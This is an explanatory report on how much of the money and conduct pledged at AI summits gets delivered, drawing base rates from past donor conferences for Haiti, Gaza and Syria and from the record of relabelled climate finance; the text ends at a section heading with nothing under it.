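# How much of what is promised at AI summits is delivered: base rates and tracking

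## What a summit pledge promises and the stages to delivery

AI summits are international meetings at which heads of government, ministers and company executives discuss the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence. The first was at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have since hosted others. Much of the news from them consists of pledges, which here means public promises of money, investment or conduct that nothing yet enforces.

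Estimating how much of a summit pledge will be delivered requires first defining delivery. If a president announces billions for data centres, delivery could mean a signed contract next spring or a running data centre in five years. Some pledges, such as a promise by a group of companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities, can't be measured in euros.

The series began with safety at Bletchley Park, where the countries attending agreed a declaration on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). Money became more prominent at later summits. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis writes that the practical product of Bletchley was the British AI Safety Institute and the practical product of Paris was philanthropic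 commitments, and he reports large infrastructure investment pledges in New Delhi. The fifth summit meets in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026), and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

| Summit | Date | Best-known promises |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Governments: a joint declaration on AI safety and a British institute to test models |
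| Seoul | May 2024 | Companies: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Paris | February 2025 | Investment: a headline figure of €109 billion for France, plus philanthropic money |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | Investment in AI infrastructure, and a declaration of principles |
| Geneva | June 2027 | None yet |

### Four kinds of promise

One summit can produce several kinds of promise. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that companies promised to publish safety frameworks (policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models), governments agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, and Britain announced up to £8.5 million in research grants.

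The grants are public money, which comes from the budget of a government or a public bank, so a parliament or a board often still has to approve it after the leader announces it. Private investment is money that a company intends to spend on assets it will own, such as a data centre. If demand or financing changes, the company can usually drop the plan without owing the host country anything. The frameworks concern company conduct, which covers how firms build, test and release their systems. The network is a government undertaking, in which states promise to build institutions or make rules.

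The distinction between the four matters most when someone adds them up. A headline figure is the total announced at or after a summit, before any check for overlap, novelty or payment. It can combine a grant with a company's building plan, even though the two fail for unrelated reasons.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that collects pledges for a coalition on digital access, sorts pledges differently. ITU's *Types of pledges* has separate headings for financial, policy and advocacy pledges. The policy heading covers reforms a government has only proposed as well as those it has enacted. An advocacy pledge consists of publicly supporting the coalition's aims, so making the pledge almost fulfils it. Counting such pledges alongside grants inflates the success rate.

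### How money gets from a speech to a working result

Public and private money pass through roughly the same steps, and each step leaves its own paperwork.

| Step | What has happened | Document that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Somebody has named a sum in public | Speech or press release |
| Pledge | A named giver has accepted an amount, a purpose and a period as its own | Official pledge list, or the giver's written statement |
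| Firm commitment | A signed contract, a budget line or a final investment decision stands behind the promise | Countersigned agreement, budget act, board decision or construction contract |
| Disbursement | The money has reached the recipient or paid for work on the project | Recipient's or trustee's payment record; audited company accounts |
| Working result | The thing the money was for is in use | Commissioning record, usage data or an evaluation |

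The distinction between an announcement and a pledge matters when someone tries to find out who owes what. The European Commission's *Supporting Syria and the Region* (2025) describes how donor conferences for Syria and its neighbours record pledges. Donors submit pledge forms beforehand and announce their sums in public. Staff record and verify the sums on the day, then release a statement with a line for each donor. Without such a list, a total cannot be attributed to individual donors.

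Pledge lists also include conditions that rarely appear in headlines. The annex to the Congo Basin Forest Partnership's *Belem Call to Action for the Congo Basin Forests* (2025) lists "intended" contributions. The World Bank Group's $1 billion is subject to board approval, and Germany's €450 million is to go largely through existing channels.

The stage after a pledge is a signed agreement. The World Bank's *GAFSP Trust Fund Financial Summary as of February 28, 2017* (2017), which covers a fund for agriculture and food security, defines a pledge as an "expression of intent" that becomes a contribution only through a countersigned agreement. The World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs) Glossary* describes such an agreement as legally binding and specifying the currency, amount and payment dates. Even then, some donors sign subject to a later vote in their legislature, and the bank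 keeps a separate category for these agreements. For private investment, the equivalent stage is the final investment decision, when a company's board approves the spending. Summits commonly produce memoranda of understanding, which normally fall short of that decision.

The word "commitment" is used for both pledges and firm commitments. Aid statisticians use it for firm commitments, and the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that compiles aid statistics, defines it as a written obligation backed by the necessary funds. Its members do not all apply that definition. According to the OECD's *Commitments' interpretation and reporting practice of selected DAC members* (2022), some countries use the word for political pledges, Australia uses it mostly for the disbursement budget of a multi-year programme, and Norway records the full amount when it signs an agreement and leaves pledges out.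 In the World Bank's funds, a "commitment" is made later still, when the fund's governing body approves spending on a project. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are pledges in the sense used here. When a press release mentions a "commitment", one therefore has to find the written obligation to know whether it is firm.

Disbursement is mostly a reliable sign that money has moved. Norway's officials told the OECD that disbursements are the right measure of a donor's effort because they leave no room for interpretation. But what counts as a disbursement varies. The World Bank's funds count a contribution as paid when the donor hands over a promissory note, which the fund turns into cash later. In the Syria reports, a disbursement is a transfer to the first recipient, often a UN agency, which may not yet have spent anything in the field.

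Donors also sometimes withdraw commitments and cancel contracts. Canada enters several dozen negative commitments a year in the OECD's database to track unspent sums.

### How a promise about conduct becomes a duty

A promise to behave in a certain way leaves less evidence, and the evidence for the first three steps is largely what the company chooses to publish.

1. Statement. The company puts its name to a text. The proof is the text with its dated list of signatories. The page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has an update log, and it matters: officials added further organisations up to February 2025, and a company that signed then was not nine months late.
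2. Published policy. The company turns the general promise into rules for itself, for instance a safety framework. The proof is a dated version of the document, preferably in an archived copy, since companies can edit their own pages.
3. Practice. The company follows its policy when it builds and releases a particular model. Test reports from before the release are evidence, and so are records of what the company did about a bad result. A policy that promises tests is no evidence that anyone ran them.
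4. Outside verification. Somebody whom the company does not control checks the practice. The proof is a report that names the model, the tests and the access the evaluators had.
5. Enforceable obligation. A court, regulator or contract partner can now act on a breach. The proof is a law, licence or contract clause in force, with a body that has the power to apply it.

Governments and companies discussed the fourth step at the first summit, at Bletchley Park. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's publication of the chair's statement, lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In it, governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their countries. The statement qualifies this role by referring to local legal frameworks and to collaboration "as appropriate", so a government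 could comply fully while testing very little.

The stages follow a less fixed order for pledges about conduct than for pledges of money. A law can require a company to publish a policy it would not otherwise have written, in which case the last step comes before the second. A company may also run careful tests for years without publishing anything, or rewrite its framework and drop a promise it once met. Every entry in a record of conduct therefore needs a date, as it does in a record of payments.

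Government pledges can involve both the stages used to track money and those used to track conduct. A new safety institute needs a budget and staff, which can be tracked as money, and a legal mandate and published work, which can be tracked as conduct. A promise to make a rule moves from a draft to a vote to the date the rule takes effect. Some pledges fit neither set of stages. In the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders affirm a "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue", and it is hard to imagine a document that could prove they had failed.

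### The delivery ratio needs a step and a date

The basic measure for pledges of money is the delivery ratio, which is the amount delivered by a stated date divided by the amount pledged. "Delivered" can refer to any step after the pledge, so the step has to appear next to the ratio.

In an invented example, a government at a summit in February 2027 pledges €100 million over three years for a public computing centre that researchers can use to train AI models. The table gives running totals, with the working result measured by the cost of the computers in use.

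| Step counted as delivery | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment | €70m | €95m | €90m |
| Disbursement | €15m | €50m | €88m |
| Working result | €0 | €20m | €80m |

Because the pledge is €100 million, each figure in millions of euros is also the delivery ratio in per cent. At the end of 2027, the minister can accurately report 70% delivery and an opposition politician 0%. At the end of 2030, their figures are ten percentage points apart. Firm commitments have fallen by then because the government cancelled a €5 million contract.

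The low early figures do not show a broken promise either. If only €30 million fell due in 2027, the government has paid half of what it owed by then, which is a much fairer criticism than "15% delivered". The World Bank's trustees make the same distinction in their accounts, recording an unpaid contribution as past due only after its agreed payment date.

Real pledges show the same pattern. In May 2024, 34 donors pledged €3.85 billion in grants for that year to Syria and the countries hosting its refugees. According to the seventeenth report in the European Commission's series *Supporting Syria and the Region* (2025), the money donors had at least committed by 31 July equalled 71% of the pledge, and the money they had disbursed equalled about 26%. By 31 December, the figures were 128% and about 73%, according to the eighteenth report.

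A ratio above 100% is a reason to look at individual donors. Germany had disbursed €1.14 billion against a pledge of €456 million, while the Commission had disbursed €40 million of its €1.56 billion and only committed or contracted the rest. If each donor's disbursements count only up to the amount it pledged, the December disbursement ratio drops from 73% to about 48%. The higher figure is reasonable for measuring the total reaching refugees, but the lower one is better for judging whether donors keep their word.

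The same conference shows how an unmet appeal differs from a broken pledge. UN agencies had estimated that their two response plans for Syria and the region needed $9 billion in 2024, and by the end of the year the plans had $2.9 billion, about a third. Nobody had promised the $9 billion, so donors could pay every euro they pledged and still leave the appeal two-thirds unfunded. Similarly, when an AI strategy paper names the investment a country needs or hopes to attract, that sum does not belong in the total of pledges against which delivery is measured.

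### From past pledges to a first estimate

A delivery ratio describes what has already happened to a pledge. For a new pledge, the best starting point is the base rate, which is the share of comparable past pledges that were delivered. Those past pledges, delivered or not, are the reference class. If 12 of 20 comparable pledges were paid in full within three years, the base rate is 60%, and the estimate of a new pledge's chance of the same outcome starts there. A signed contract would be a reason to raise the estimate.

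A fair base rate compares pledges of the same age, because governments have had less time to pay newer ones. The Global Fund's *Pledges and Contributions* lists what governments have pledged and contributed to the international fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Across the funding periods from 2001 to 2022, contributions come to about 96% of pledges. Including the two newest periods, 2023–2025 and 2026–2028, lowers the figure to 84%. The drop does not necessarily mean that governments have become less reliable, since contributions for 2026–2028 stood at 25% of pledges and much of the remaining money was probably not due yet.

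The delivery rate also depends on whether one counts promises or money. Of the 34 donors for Syria, 19 had met or nearly met their pledges by July 2024 and 30 (88%) had done so by December, counting commitments. The money committed was 128% of the amount pledged.

Most of the disagreement is over which reference class to use. The Global Fund's donors are governments that return every few years to an institution that publishes what each of them still owes. Its 96% may be a decent starting point for a government grant to an established international fund, but it would be a poor one for a company's plan to build a data centre, which is closer to the investments announced at earlier business summits. It has no bearing on whether a company tests its models. A narrower class gives a better match, but AI summits have existed only since 2023 and many of their pledges are still running, so a class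 limited to them would be small and incomplete. For now, the estimates have to rely on older promises from other fields.

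## How much of the money pledged at humanitarian conferences is paid

After a war or a natural disaster, governments and international banks often hold a pledging conference, where they announce aid for the affected country. Officials later counted what donors had paid after some of these conferences, which makes them a useful reference class for public money promised at AI summits. Two to three years after the conferences on rebuilding Haiti and Gaza, donors had paid a little over half of what they pledged. At the conferences for Syria and its neighbours, held almost every year, donors have usually committed more than they pledged. Some of this difference is real, but some comes from how officials counted the money.

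### Oxfam's 47%

The aid charity Oxfam (2015) compared pledges with payments for three recovery conferences.

| Conference | Pledged | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, January 2007 | $7.53bn | $3.70bn | 49.1% |
| Haiti, March 2010 | $5.37bn | $3.01bn | 56.0% |
| Gaza, October 2014 | $3.51bn | $0.97bn | 27.5% |
| Together | $16.42bn | $7.67bn | 47% |

Donors varied widely in how much of their pledges they paid. Of the 47 countries that had pledged money to Haiti, 11 had paid nothing and another 10 had paid less than half of what they pledged. Eight of the 46 countries that promised aid to Gaza had paid nothing.

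The 47% is a pooled ratio, meaning all the money paid divided by all the money pledged. It gives larger pledge totals more weight, so Lebanon, with 46% of the dollars, affects it most. The plain average of the three ratios is 44%. It weights each conference equally, so it is the better starting point for estimating the ratio for a fourth conference of unknown size. Without Gaza, the pooled ratio is 52%, which is closer to what donors pay when they have had several years to do it.

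Gaza needs separate treatment because Oxfam's data for it stop in mid-May 2015, seven months after the conference, and donors had until 2017 to pay. Much of the missing money was not yet due, so it should not be counted as a failure to pay.

The choice of conferences is a harder problem. Oxfam picked these three because someone had tracked the money, and it noted that few pledging conferences make this possible. If donors pay more when their pledges are tracked, the typical conference does worse than 47%. An older case points the same way. In 2010, an Oxfam spokesperson said that less than a third of the $9 billion promised after Hurricane Mitch hit Central America in 1998 had materialised. But Oxfam was campaigning for donors to pay on both occasions (it released the 2015 figures as a conference on recovery from Ebola opened in New York), so it had little reason to look for conferences where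 donors had kept their promises. Three conferences are too few to show whether 47% is too high or too low.

The Ebola conference shows how a pledge can go untracked. When a reporter asked how the UN Development Programme would make sure that donors paid, its head said staff would contact them. The reporter could find no mechanism for publishing the results, according to IPS's *Pledges for Humanitarian Aid Fall Far Short of Deliveries* (2015). Oxfam's Gregory Adams also told IPS that the 47% figure may overstate how much reaches the affected countries, because many donors publish incomplete data on where their aid goes.

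### What later counts found in Haiti and Gaza

The UN's special envoy for Haiti published several counts of how much of the money pledged at one conference had been paid, and they seem inconsistent at first. The share paid starts at 64%, falls to 38%, rises to 53% and then falls again.

| Count | Paid so far | Pledges included | Official ratio | Share of the final $5.37bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 | $1.28bn | $2.01bn | 63.6% | 24% |
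| June 2011 | $1.74bn | $4.6bn | 37.8% | 32% |
| January 2012 | $2.38bn | $4.50bn | 52.9% | 44% |
| April 2012 | $2.48bn | $5.48bn | 45.3% | 46% |
| December 2012 | $3.01bn | $5.37bn | 56.0% | 56% |

The ratio of payments to pledges fell because later counts included more years of pledges, not because donors took money back. The first count, which KFF (2011) reported, covered only pledges for 2010. *Analysis shows 52.9 percent disbursement rate for Haiti recovery* (2012), from the UN Office of the Special Envoy for Haiti, covered 2010 and 2011. By April, the office had added pledges for 2012, according to CEPR (2012), a Washington think tank. Each addition raised the total pledged sharply, while payments grew slowly. Measured against one fixed total, as in the last column, the ratio only rises.

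The 56% that Oxfam used in 2015 comes from the last count, which shows what donors had paid to Haiti 33 months after the conference and leaves out anything they paid later. HaitiLibre's *International Community, promises kept to 56% (2010-2012)* (2013) reports that, in that count, 18 of 55 donors had paid in full and nine of the 12 largest had paid more than 66%. A few large donors must have been far behind for the total to be 56%.

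Other figures for Haiti are easy to confuse with this one. The headline figure on the day was $9.9 billion, of which $5.26 billion was short-term aid, according to Devex's *Haiti conference in New York highlights and sidelights*. Ramachandran (2012), in *Haiti*, used a wider total of $12.62 billion that included emergency relief, and found that official donors had paid 47.8%. Donors still had about eight years left, because that money was for 2010 to 2020, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Where did the aid money go*, so the 47.8% doesn't show a worse record than the 56%.

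The Gaza record is more informative because the World Bank collected donors' payment plans as well as their payments, so readers can compare what donors had paid by a given date with what they had planned to pay by then. The July 2016 figures come from the World Bank's *Reconstructing Gaza* (2016), and the planned sums and the final count come from the World Bank (2017).

| Count | Paid | Planned by then | Share of the whole pledge | Share of the planned sum |
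|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | $967m | $1,774m | 28% | 55% |
| July 2016 | $1,596m | $2,929m | 46% | 54% |
| End of 2016 | $1,796m | $3,192m | 51% | 56% |

The share of the whole pledge that had been paid nearly doubled, so Oxfam's 27.5% came far too early to judge the donors by. But the last column shows that they had paid a bit over half of what they had planned to pay by then, both after seven months and after 26. They had planned to pay 91% of the pledge by the end of 2016. At the pace of the time, the World Bank expected them to finish at the end of 2019, two years late.

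Replacing Oxfam's Gaza figure with the later one raises the pooled ratio for the three conferences from 47% to 52%, and the plain average is also 52%. A reasonable first guess is that a little over half of a multi-year reconstruction pledge will be paid within two or three years. This is a weaker guide to the final total, since some of the remainder may arrive late.

Much of the money that donors do pay also goes to things other than reconstruction. Of the $1.8 billion paid for Gaza, $670 million went to the priorities in the official recovery plan, covering 17% of the needs the plan had identified. The rest went to uses such as emergency aid, fuel and support for the Palestinian Authority's budget.

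### The Syria conferences

At a conference on Syria in London in February 2016, donors pledged $6 billion in grants for that year. By mid-April they had committed $1.16 billion, or 19%, according to Concern Worldwide's *Still Paying The Price?* (2016). Of the 47 donors, only Australia, Malta and Lithuania had committed their full pledges. Eighteen had committed nothing, including Kuwait, which had co-hosted the conference. Britain, another co-host, had 96% of its pledge outstanding.

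Donors later delivered most of the money. Bates (2016) reported in *Syria*, a parliamentary answer on behalf of Britain's aid department, that donors had made firm commitments of $6.3 billion and delivered $4.7 billion by 21 September. A year after the conference, they had allocated $8 billion and spent $6.2 billion of it, according to the UK government's *Patel* (2017). Britain, which would have ranked near the bottom of donors in April, had spent £550 million against a pledge of £510 million.

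That total again hid some donors' shortfalls. More than a fifth of the donors either had not delivered or were spending money without reporting it in a coordinated way, so the British government could not class them all as defaulters.

The European Union took over the series in 2017 and continued to track the pledges. EU Neighbours South's *Supporting the future of Syria and the region* (2019) reported that donors had exceeded their grant pledge for 2018 by almost 40%. Donors exceeded their grant pledges by even more in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The table covers grants for the year of each conference and counts money that donors had at least committed by about the end of that year.

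| Year | Pledged | Committed or paid | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.0bn | $8.0bn | 133% | UK government |
| 2018 | $4.3bn | just under $6bn | almost 140% | EU Neighbours South |
| 2020 | $4.9bn | $7.6bn | 155% | European Commission |
| 2021 | $4.4bn | $7.5bn | 170% | European Commission |
| 2022 | €4.1bn | €7.3bn | 178% | European Commission |
| 2024 | €3.9bn | €4.9bn | 128% | European Commission |

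None of this includes loans, which often made up most of the announcement and which Jordan, Lebanon, Turkey and other borrowers would have to repay. The London conference produced over $12 billion in grants and over $41 billion in loans for 2016 to 2020, according to the second tracking report on that conference, by the British government. The 2018 conference added $21.2 billion in loans over three years.

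Loans also started more slowly. The European Commission reported that by the end of August 2020, donors had already exceeded that year's grant pledge, while lenders had committed only 14% of theirs. The following March, EU Neighbours South's *Brussels Conference on “Supporting the future of Syria and the region”* (2021) put the loans at 90% of the €6.2 billion pledged. For the 2024 conference, the figure was 89% by December. The European Investment Bank was at 85% of its €2 billion and the World Bank at 77% of its €369 million. These percentages cover loans that lenders have made available, but a government may take years to draw the money.

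Counting grants and loans together can make donors seem to have fallen far short even when they have paid most of the grants they pledged. The National's *Humanitarians disappointed by new round of shrinking pledges for Syria* (2024) compares €4.3 billion in disbursements with the €9.6 billion pledged a year earlier, which works out at 45%. Grants made up €4.6 billion of that pledge, so if all the disbursed money was grants, donors had paid 93% of them.

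### Why Syria looks so much better than Haiti

Some of the difference comes from how payments are counted. The Syria reports count every new grant to the region as a contribution, whether or not the donor mentioned it at the conference. The counts for Haiti and Gaza include only payments against the pledges themselves. By December 2012, donors had paid Haiti another $1.01 billion for general development, which the UN envoy's office left out of its count. Including it, as the Syria trackers presumably would have, raises Haiti's ratio from 56% to 75%. That is close to the 73% of the 2024 Syria pledge that donors had disbursed by December 2024, although the Syria donors took seven months and the Haiti donors took 33.

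The stage at which money is counted also differs. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) runs a public database, the Financial Tracking Service, which sorts humanitarian funding into pledges, commitments and paid contributions. A commitment is a contractual obligation to give a recipient a specified amount. A paid contribution can consist of goods as well as money.

OCHA collects the data from donor governments and recipient agencies, and also picks up pledges from conferences, donors' websites and the media. It leaves pledges out of the files it publishes in the standard format for aid data, but a "funding" total drawn from the database can still include money that donors have not paid. Development Initiatives' *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2020* (2020), for example, combines legally binding commitments with paid contributions in its figures for Covid-19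 aid. The service also does not track development aid, as Concern Worldwide pointed out, so its data cannot show what share of all pledges was paid after a conference like London, where donors pledged both humanitarian and development aid.

The largest real difference is probably in what donors promised. At the Syria conferences they mostly pledge grants for the current year, often from budgets that parliaments have already approved. In 2020 they met on 30 June and had exceeded their pledge two months later. They are unlikely to have found, approved and contracted $5 billion in nine weeks. Soon after the London conference, Development Initiatives' *To meet the urgent needs of people affected by the Syria crisis* found that donors had committed less money after it than before it. If pledges partly consist of spending already under way, a high delivery ratio is to be expected. The ratio is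 therefore a poor measure of additionality, the part of the money that would not have been spent without the pledge.

The Haiti and Gaza pledges were harder to deliver than the Syria pledges because donors promised money over several years, for projects that did not yet exist, in places where the government was weak or absent. An AI summit can produce both kinds of promise. A research grant from this year's science budget resembles the Syria pledges, while a five-year plan for a public computing centre on an empty site is closer to the Haiti pledges. For the computing centre, about half of the pledged money would be a better starting guess than 128%.

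### Who pays late, and why

Only a few conferences have donor-by-donor tables. These can show which donors paid late, but not how much of the delay was due to the donor rather than the country, the project or the size of the pledge.

In Gaza, most of the shortfall came from four large pledges. By the end of 2016, 31 of the 53 participants had paid in full, but they were mostly small donors. Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had together pledged $1.9 billion, more than half the total, and had paid 22% of it. Everyone else had paid about 86%. Few donors had paid close to the conference's overall rate of 51%, so a forecaster who knew only what each donor had pledged would have done better to treat the two groups separately.

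The share a country pays of what it promises or approves can vary widely from one crisis to another. Qatar had paid 22% of its Gaza pledge after more than two years, but it disbursed 76% of its 2024 pledge for Syria within seven months. Its Gaza pledge was about 13 times as large, which may explain part of the difference. The United States paid its Gaza pledge in full, but by June 2011 it had disbursed only 13.7% of the aid its legislature had approved for Haiti, according to CEPR's *Donor Aid Disbursements Increase 0.6 Percentage Points in 2.5 Months*.

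Donors tend to give political reasons for waiting. Some held back money for Gaza until the Palestinian Authority returned to the territory, according to The National's *Not a single destroyed home in Gaza has been rebuilt*. Restrictions on building materials also delayed projects that donors might have paid for. The World Bank nevertheless listed faster payment as the donors' responsibility and described the shortage of money as a cause of slow rebuilding. Donors can therefore be waiting for progress that depends on their money.

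The same excuse seems less convincing in Haiti. Many donors claimed they were waiting for a new government to take office, but CEPR found that payments rose by only about $30 million between March and June 2011.

Twenty-one months after the conference on Haiti's earthquake, donors had paid 53% of what they had pledged for 2010 and 2011. Gaza reached 51% after 26 months, so the advantage of a natural disaster over a war, if there was one, was small. In 2010, Mark Schneider of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, told PBS that donors would probably honour the bulk of their initial Haiti pledges, because most fell due within 18 months and disasters are easier to fund than recovery from conflict. He added that donors assume there will be no emergency at home.

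Donors seem more likely to pay once they have signed an agreement. In the World Bank's trust fund for agriculture and food security, donors had paid $1,221.0 million of the $1,241.4 million under signed agreements by June 2016, or 98%, according to the World Bank (2016). The World Bank also recorded that the Haiti Reconstruction Fund, which pooled a small part of the aid to Haiti, had received signed contributions of $396 million by the end of 2014 and had no pledges outstanding. Part of this is self-selection, since a donor that doubts it will pay can avoid signing. The reason hardly matters for forecasting, because either way most of the risk of non-payment has gone once a donor has signed.

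The evidence on publicity is less encouraging. The British government published its Syria tracker partly to shame donors into paying, and donors did exceed their pledges. But the UN envoy's office published regular counts for Haiti, and the World Bank did so for Gaza, where late payers stayed late for years even though a public table named them. Tracking may still have helped, since nobody knows what donors would have paid without it, but it clearly wasn't enough to make them all pay on time.

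### After the aid cuts

When governments, above all the United States, cut their aid budgets in 2025, the first effect at the Syria conference was smaller pledges. Donors promised €5.8 billion that March (Al-Monitor, 2025), down from €7.5 billion in 2024. Grants fell from €5.0 billion to €4.2 billion and loans from €2.5 billion to €1.6 billion, even though the European Commission said it was increasing its own support. EU officials named the American cuts as a major cause (Reuters, *EU conference pledges $6.3b for Syria's recovery*, 2025).

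A delivery ratio does not show this kind of drop. Donors who halve their pledge and then pay all of it score 100%, even though the refugees get half as much. The ratio measures whether donors keep their pledges, so a tracker has to publish the amounts alongside it.

A World Bank fund for Donald Trump's Board of Peace, a body meant to coordinate Gaza's reconstruction, had received no money by late May 2026, according to Statement's *Gaza Reconstruction Fund Empty Despite Billions in Pledges* (2026), which cited the *Financial Times* and AFP. Pledges linked to the initiative came to $17 billion. Some donors had sent or earmarked money through other channels, including a JPMorgan account with weaker transparency requirements. The fund's delivery ratio was zero, but the ratio for the whole initiative was higher and is much harder to check from outside.

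## Existing money relabelled as new: the climate finance record

Donors at the Syria conferences may have pledged some money that they were going to spend anyway. Critics suspect the same of climate finance, the money that rich countries provide to help poorer ones cut emissions and cope with a warmer climate. Officially, rich countries met their best-known climate finance goal two years late. Researchers who examined the money these countries reported found that between about a third and a half of it was not new under lenient tests, and that hardly any of it was new under stricter ones.

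### The promise of $100 billion a year

At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries set themselves the goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. Public money, development bank lending and private investment attracted by public money could all count towards this goal. In the Copenhagen Accord, they also promised "new and additional resources" approaching $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 (quoted in Brown, Bird and Schalatek, 2010, *Climate Finance Additionality*).

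Some donors have since argued that "new and additional" covers only the $30 billion. Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi (2021) reject this in *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion “New and Additional”?*, because the two promises appear close together in the text and climate agreements since 1992 have asked for additional money. Their reading seems more natural, and they report that most countries and observers share it. But the accord did not specify what the money should be additional to. Within months, IIED's *Copenhagen’s climate finance promise* (2010), a briefing from an environment and development think tank, pointed out that the pledge had no baseline year and no method for setting one.

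The phrase was already 20 years old by then. *Seeing Double* (Hattle, 2023), a report for the aid charity CARE, traces it to a 1989 UN General Assembly decision. UN reviews later listed eight possible definitions, but governments adopted none of them.

Governments have not agreed on what counts as climate finance. Joe Thwaites, who works on the subject at an American environmental group, blames developed countries for opposing a definition that would exclude certain financial instruments, and oil states for opposing one that would exclude fossil fuel projects (Gabbatiss, Deleja-Hotko and colleagues, 2024, *COP29*, Carbon Brief).

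The OECD has tracked the $100 billion climate finance goal since 2015, at the request of donor countries. It counted $83.3 billion for 2020, which fell short of the goal, and $115.9 billion for 2022, the first year above it. The total was $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

The main dispute is over what these reported sums mean. They include loans at face value and money that donors have not yet paid. For 2024, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, traced $60.4 billion in payments against $101.6 billion of reported public finance. Even money that donors have paid may have come out of an existing aid budget. Gabbatiss and colleagues recount that in 2015 India's finance ministry counted only payments from climate funds it considered new and additional,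 and its total was one twenty-sixth of the OECD's.

### How a label raises the total

Relabelling takes four steps, and the budget does not change at any of them.

1. An aid agency plans a project for ordinary development reasons, for instance a €50 million water system for a growing town.
2. An official adds a climate tag, because the new pipes will also help the town through droughts.
3. The donor counts a fixed share of the project's budget as climate finance. At 40%, that is €20 million.
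4. The donor's reported climate finance rises by €20 million. The town gets the water system it would have got anyway.

The tag may be accurate, since the pipes may well help in a drought, but the extra €20 million should not be counted as new money.

Most donors tag aid projects with Rio markers, named after the 1992 conference in Rio de Janeiro that produced three UN environmental treaties. The system was introduced in 1998 to show which projects served those treaties. A "principal" tag means that a climate aim was fundamental to the project's design and that the project would not have gone ahead without it. A "significant" tag means that officials adapted the project to serve a climate aim but would have funded it anyway. The markers were never meant to measure amounts of money, but 18 of the 23 donors that answered a 2022 OECD survey based their climate finance reports to the UN on them,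 according to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* (2024).

Each donor chooses what percentage of a tagged project's budget to count as climate finance. Nearly all count the whole budget of a project tagged "principal" (Switzerland counts 85%). For projects tagged "significant", most count between 30% and 50%, but the Czech Republic, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia have counted 100% (Mitchell and Wickstead, 2024, *Has the $100 Billion Climate Goal Been Reached?*). When Development Initiatives asked officials how they had chosen their percentage, common answers were that it was a reasonable approximation or that other donors used something similar.

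The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a country spends €1 billion a year on aid and tags €100 million of it as principal and €300 million as significant. Its officials then tag another €200 million of existing projects as significant.

| Share of "significant" projects counted | Reported climate finance before retagging | After retagging |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | €190m | €250m |
| 40% | €220m | €300m |
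| 50% | €250m | €350m |
| 100% | €400m | €600m |

The country spends the same €1 billion on the same projects in every row. If it both retags projects and moves from 30% to 50%, its reported climate finance rises by 84%, from €190 million to €350 million.

Some donors, including Britain and the United States, estimate the climate share of each project separately, which can be much more precise. Britain split an urban poverty programme in Bangladesh into five parts and counted only the two that dealt with climate, which made up 48% of the spending in 2022. But outsiders cannot check the shares if a donor does not publish them. France tagged a loan for a bus system in Dar es Salaam as "significant", yet it appears to have counted the whole loan in its report to the UN.

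### Evidence that tagging has become looser

Development Initiatives took the OECD's records of bilateral aid, which goes directly from one country to another, and grouped the spending by climate tag. Between 2009 and 2021, spending on projects with a "principal" tag, where climate was the main aim, rose by 195%, about as fast as bilateral aid as a whole. Spending on projects with a "significant" tag, where climate was not the main aim, rose by 1,010%.

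That figure is striking partly because the starting amount was so small. In *Study highlights rise in ‘climate finance’ for non-climate projects*, Merrick (2024) reports that significant projects grew from $0.67 billion to $7.49 billion and principal ones from $3.87 billion to $11.4 billion, so principal projects added slightly more dollars. However, these amounts appear to count only 40% of each significant project, the share that Development Initiatives assumed in its estimates. At full value, significant projects account for about 70% of the growth.

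Another part of the rise comes from better record-keeping. Donors had not checked $37.4 billion of aid for climate aims in 2009, compared with $4.0 billion in 2021. Some of the unchecked projects plainly belonged in the total, such as one for "reforestation for renewable energy in Rwanda". Development Initiatives estimated that if the unchecked aid had the same mix of tags as the rest, bilateral climate finance would have grown just under threefold between 2009 and 2022, instead of fivefold. The correction is smaller in dollars, reducing the increase from $17.9 billion to $15.2 billion.

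Neither figure shows whether officials now tag projects that their predecessors would have left untagged. To test this, Development Initiatives trained a language model on the project descriptions and tags of Britain's foreign ministry from 2022, then ran it on older projects. Of the projects that the model classed as climate-related, 85% had a climate tag in 2022, compared with 56% in 2011. By the 2022 standard, the ministry's climate finance had grown by 7% since 2016, compared with 34% in the official figures. If officials now mention climate more often in project descriptions to justify a tag, the model will miss some of the older projects and understate the change in tagging.

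Donors also disagree about how to classify the same work. Between 2013 and 2016, Sweden, Denmark and Japan all gave general funding to the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Sweden tagged climate adaptation as a principal objective of its funding, Denmark tagged it as a significant objective, and Japan didn't tag it at all. All three were paying for the same work, so at most one of them can have been right, unless their motives differed.

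### What auditors found in Denmark and Britain

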